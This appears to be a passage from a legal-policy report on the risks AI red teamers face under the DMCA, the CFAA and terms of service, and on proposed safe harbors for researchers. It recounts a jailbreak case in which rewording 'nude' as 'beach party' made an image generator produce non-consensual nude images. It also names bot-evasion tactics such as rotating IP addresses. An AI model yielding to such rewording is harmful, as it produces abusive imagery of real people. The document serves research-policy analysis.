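Reddit, whose posts appear in Google's results, sued SerpApi and one of its customers, the AI search company Perplexity, in New York. On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of Reddit's Section 1201 claims to proceed. Whitford (2026), in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, called this a broad interpretation of the law. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard could not control access to material that any human visitor can read. Engelmayer disagreed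 and compared SearchGuard to a facial recognition lock that opens a house to residents but not to visitors (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026).

In Engelmayer's view, a barrier can be an access control even if it lets other people through, which undercuts the reasoning Perlmutter took from *CouponCabin*. His ruling weakens her finding on simple rate limits less, because SearchGuard requires a browser to supply information, while a rate limit only requires the user to wait.

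A California court dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi, but its reasoning gives researchers little comfort. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on July 20 that SearchGuard could not control access to a protected work where the search results contained no copyrighted material. Where the results did contain copyrighted material, such as licensed images, Google had not shown that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect it. However, she found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention.

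She dismissed Google's amended complaint on November 9. According to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), her two orders accepted that disguising browsers, rotating IP addresses and solving tests meant to exclude bots can all count as circumvention. Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) noted that she had not declared the scraping lawful and had given Google until November 30 to amend its complaint again.

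An AI company could avoid some of Google's difficulties, because it may own the copyright in its interface and other software, and it can authorize the barriers around its own work. But US copyright law requires a human author, so much of what a chatbot or image generator produces may not be protected by copyright. If a barrier restricts access only to unprotected output, the first part of the California ruling would help the researcher.

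Both judges were deciding whether the claims could go forward, so they assumed the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. They were also dealing with a business that, according to Google, sends hundreds of millions of automated queries a day. A researcher's test is far smaller, but the statutory definition of circumvention does not depend on scale or motive. The rulings leave the researcher in the example fairly safe when rewording prompts or waiting for a limit to pass, but they make it much riskier to rotate IP addresses to get past a system that blocks bots.

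New accounts fall in between. The older rulings on valid passwords still favor the researcher. But a company might check new customers' credit cards and IP addresses against a list of people it has banned. It could then argue that a banned researcher who changes these details is getting past a lock that opens for everyone else, much like the one in Engelmayer's comparison.

Appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention violates Section 1201 only when it has some connection to copyright infringement. If that connection is necessary, fair use could protect a researcher who has circumvented an access control. Engelmayer did not have to settle the question because he found that Reddit's allegations met the requirement.

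## What legal risks remain for AI red teamers, and what safe harbors have been proposed?

Even if every court adopted Perlmutter's reading of Section 1201, people who test hosted AI systems without permission could still lose their accounts, be sued for breach of contract, or face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). None of these risks depends on whether a safeguard is an access control. Researchers have therefore asked for safe harbors, which are rules or promises that protect testers who follow stated conditions.

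### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company agrees to its terms of service, which usually include a policy on prohibited uses. Testing whether a chatbot will write racist abuse requires asking it for some, which the policy probably forbids. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common research methods such as jailbreaks. A company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing.

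The company would normally have to show a loss to win more than token damages for breach of contract, which is hard if the tester paid for a subscription and sent a few hundred prompts. Suspending the tester's account is cheaper than suing and doesn't require a judge, and it can also end other projects that rely on the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies had other reasons for the suspensions.

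Boucher, a trust and safety researcher, described one case in a statement prepared with the Hacking Policy Council for the Copyright Office. He found that a major image generator would reliably produce non-consensual nude images, against its own rules, if the user wrote "beach party" instead of "nude" and then asked for variations. The company had no bounty program and no private channel for reporting such flaws, so he published his finding. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced it, and the company suspended Boucher's account without explanation or appeal. A second journalist then found the flaw was still there.

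Boucher stopped the research because he believed that testing from a second account would expose him to liability under the DMCA. If courts adopt Perlmutter's view that creating a new account is not circumvention, he would no longer need to fear that liability. But he would still have no account, and the company's terms would still forbid the work.

Fear of reprisal can also change what researchers study and publish. In informal discussions, Longpre and coauthors heard from colleagues who sometimes shared findings only with close contacts, or tested text rather than images because images seemed more likely to cause trouble. The sample left out people who had decided against such research altogether, so it does not measure how much work the fear prevents.

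### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or exceed authorized access, and allows civil suits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. A paying customer who asks a chatbot for forbidden content therefore probably does not violate the CFAA just by breaking the usage policy.

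The risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is greater for a tester who returns after a suspension, because the company can argue that it has withdrawn all permission to use its computers. A valid new password may defeat a claim of circumvention under Section 1201, but it does not prove that the company authorized the access. Extracting hidden instructions or other customers' data is also riskier than getting a model to give a rude answer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that applying the Act to adversarial prompts is legally complicated.

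In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. The department's definition of such research closely matches the one in the security research exemption.

The policy therefore has the same gap as the exemption. Geiger and Chopra warned that existing protections may not cover tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxicity, because such tests are not necessarily "security" or "safety" work. They also reported that the Department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws.

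The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so an AI company can still sue a tester who clearly meets the definition if it believes the tester accessed its servers without permission. States also have their own computer crime laws, and the Department can change its policy without asking Congress.

Sharing the results can create a separate legal risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 broadly protects organizations that exchange information for cybersecurity purposes. Geiger and Chopra saw no equally clear protection for organizations that share information about other AI flaws, such as a bank that warns other banks of racial bias in a model they all use.

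### The proposal for two safe harbors

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues, including Reid Southen, compared the policies of seven AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, safe harbors or both, but these covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the group found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

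The group asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first, a *legal safe harbor*, would protect good-faith researchers who followed the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules on what outsiders may test and how they should report flaws. The company would promise to:

1. bring no DMCA claim for circumventing its technical measures;
2. treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws;
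3. waive any terms of service that would forbid the research;
4. make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith, if somebody else sued.

This protection would cover tests for any output that the usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and stolen passwords. In return, researchers would test only the systems that the company had listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

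A company that promised not to sue researchers could still suspend their accounts, so Longpre and colleagues also proposed a *technical safe harbor*. In one version, a university or other trusted body would vet researchers in advance and give them access through its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. The company could then trace any misuse to the institution that had vouched for the user. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. The group conceded that a company might accept only a few partners or exclude its critics.

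The other version relies on appeals. A company would publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended, ideally after an independent review. Companies may find this easier to accept because they would still control who gets access. It protects researchers less, because providers often change hosted models, and a researcher who waits weeks for an appeal may return to a different system from the one they had been studying.

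### What companies have promised since

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. The word "academic" might exclude an independent tester like Boucher.

Most companies had not gone much further a year later. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. IBM (2025) issued a safe harbor policy the same month, but it covered only research into "a security flaw or vulnerability". IBM also added itself to the usual list of parties that research must not harm, so a tester who published an embarrassing result might have to argue that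 bad publicity does not count as harm.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the closest match to the 2024 proposal, a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them over authorized work. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, who had spoken in support of the Class 4 exemption, told CyberScoop that the framework built on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbor for security research.

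The new framework covers "unintended outputs" and "safety bypasses" as well as security flaws, according to HackerOne's guide for customers. Under the guide, a company and a researcher who disagree about good faith should look to best practices and standards, so that the company is not the only judge. The company also may not withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne says the recommendations behind the framework include Senator Warner's 2024 letter and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

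Companies have their own reason to sign up. Some privacy laws require them to report data breaches, and HackerOne argues that a clear statement of authorization may help show that a researcher's access was not a breach.

However, the safe harbor covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. It does not solve the problem of faults in another company's underlying model, which Cohen described at the 2024 hearing, unless that company also adopts it. Adoption also does not change the list of systems a company opens to testing, so a company could display the badge while excluding its most popular model.

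When HackerOne announced the framework, it named Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the new safe harbor. The announced commitments did not include keeping or restoring accounts, although an exemption from the terms of service would remove the usual ground for suspending them.

### Would a safe harbor protect the wrong people?

A safe harbor raises the worry that anyone caught asking a chatbot how to make a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answered with an argument that Abdo and colleagues made in 2022 about social media research. Protection would depend on people's conduct, which a court or company would judge afterwards, rather than on their claim to be researchers. Someone who used the instructions or never reported the flaw would break the conditions and have no protection.

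This works well for lawsuits, because a company loses little by waiting to see what the tester does before deciding whether to sue. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees an account collecting weapon instructions has to act before it can know whether the user will report the findings. Vetting researchers in advance would help, but would favor those with university backing. The appeals version lets the company suspend an account first and reinstate it later. That seems a reasonable burden on people testing the most dangerous subjects, but it is harder to justify for someone comparing portraits of doctors and cleaners.

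Good faith is also hard to define. Longpre and colleagues reported that AI researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts that exposed a flaw. A rule that relies on "best practices" to settle disputes, as HackerOne's does, gives less guidance when researchers still disagree about what those practices are.

The 90-day period of silence makes sense for a software flaw, since publishing earlier would help attackers exploit it before the company could fix it. But if a program is unfairly refusing loans, there may be no attacker to guard against, and the applicants have an interest in knowing sooner.

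Providers also have duties to prevent misuse. Longpre and colleagues replied that a safe harbor would not change these duties, since it would protect only research that was otherwise lawful. That would leave some important tests unprotected, because in some jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly prompt a model for certain kinds of content, especially images and video, whatever the purpose. A company's promise not to sue does not prevent criminal prosecution, so the group recommended that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors for such tests.

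### Other routes to protection

Each route covers a different part of the risk:

| Route | Account suspension | Civil claims | Criminal charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | Only if the company promises to protect or restore accounts | The company's own claims | None, though permission makes a hacking charge harder to prove |
| Justice Department policy | None | None | Federal CFAA charges over good-faith security research |
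| Section 1201 exemption | None | Circumvention claims only | Circumvention charges only |
| Act of Congress | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Company promises are the quickest to obtain and cover the claims a tester is most likely to face, but companies that dislike scrutiny are the least likely to make them. An act of Congress could bind every company and is the only route in the table that could cover every column. In her 2024 recommendation for the U.S. Copyright Office, Perlmutter noted that important issues beyond the Librarian's authority might be matters for Congress or other agencies.

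Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to offer bounties and protections for security research, but not yet for AI safety research. Geiger and Chopra saw the renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law as a chance for Congress to extend it to AI flaws. They also warned that the existing protections for security research had taken several years of advocacy.

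In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, which would reorganize the Copyright Office, the body in charge of exemptions, among other agencies. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argued in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that the bill was much more than the technical change its supporters presented. The bill would not create a safe harbor for researchers.

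### The tenth rulemaking

The rulemaking that offers the next chance for a Section 1201 exemption is already under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28, 2026, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which met serious opposition and will need new evidence.

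The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the security research exemption, which is therefore on course to continue from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office renews exemptions only as written, so anyone who wanted this one to cover bias testing had to file a separate petition by August 24, 2026.

The Office grouped the proposals for new and expanded exemptions and the contested renewal into ten classes. Its overview of the proceeding gives the subject of only one, Class 8 (computer programs and repair), so it does not show whether any class covers AI trustworthiness research.

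Supporters of each class must file their evidence and legal arguments by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. If none of the ten classes covers AI trustworthiness research, supporters of an exemption for it will probably have to wait for the following cycle, whose exemptions would be due in October 2030.
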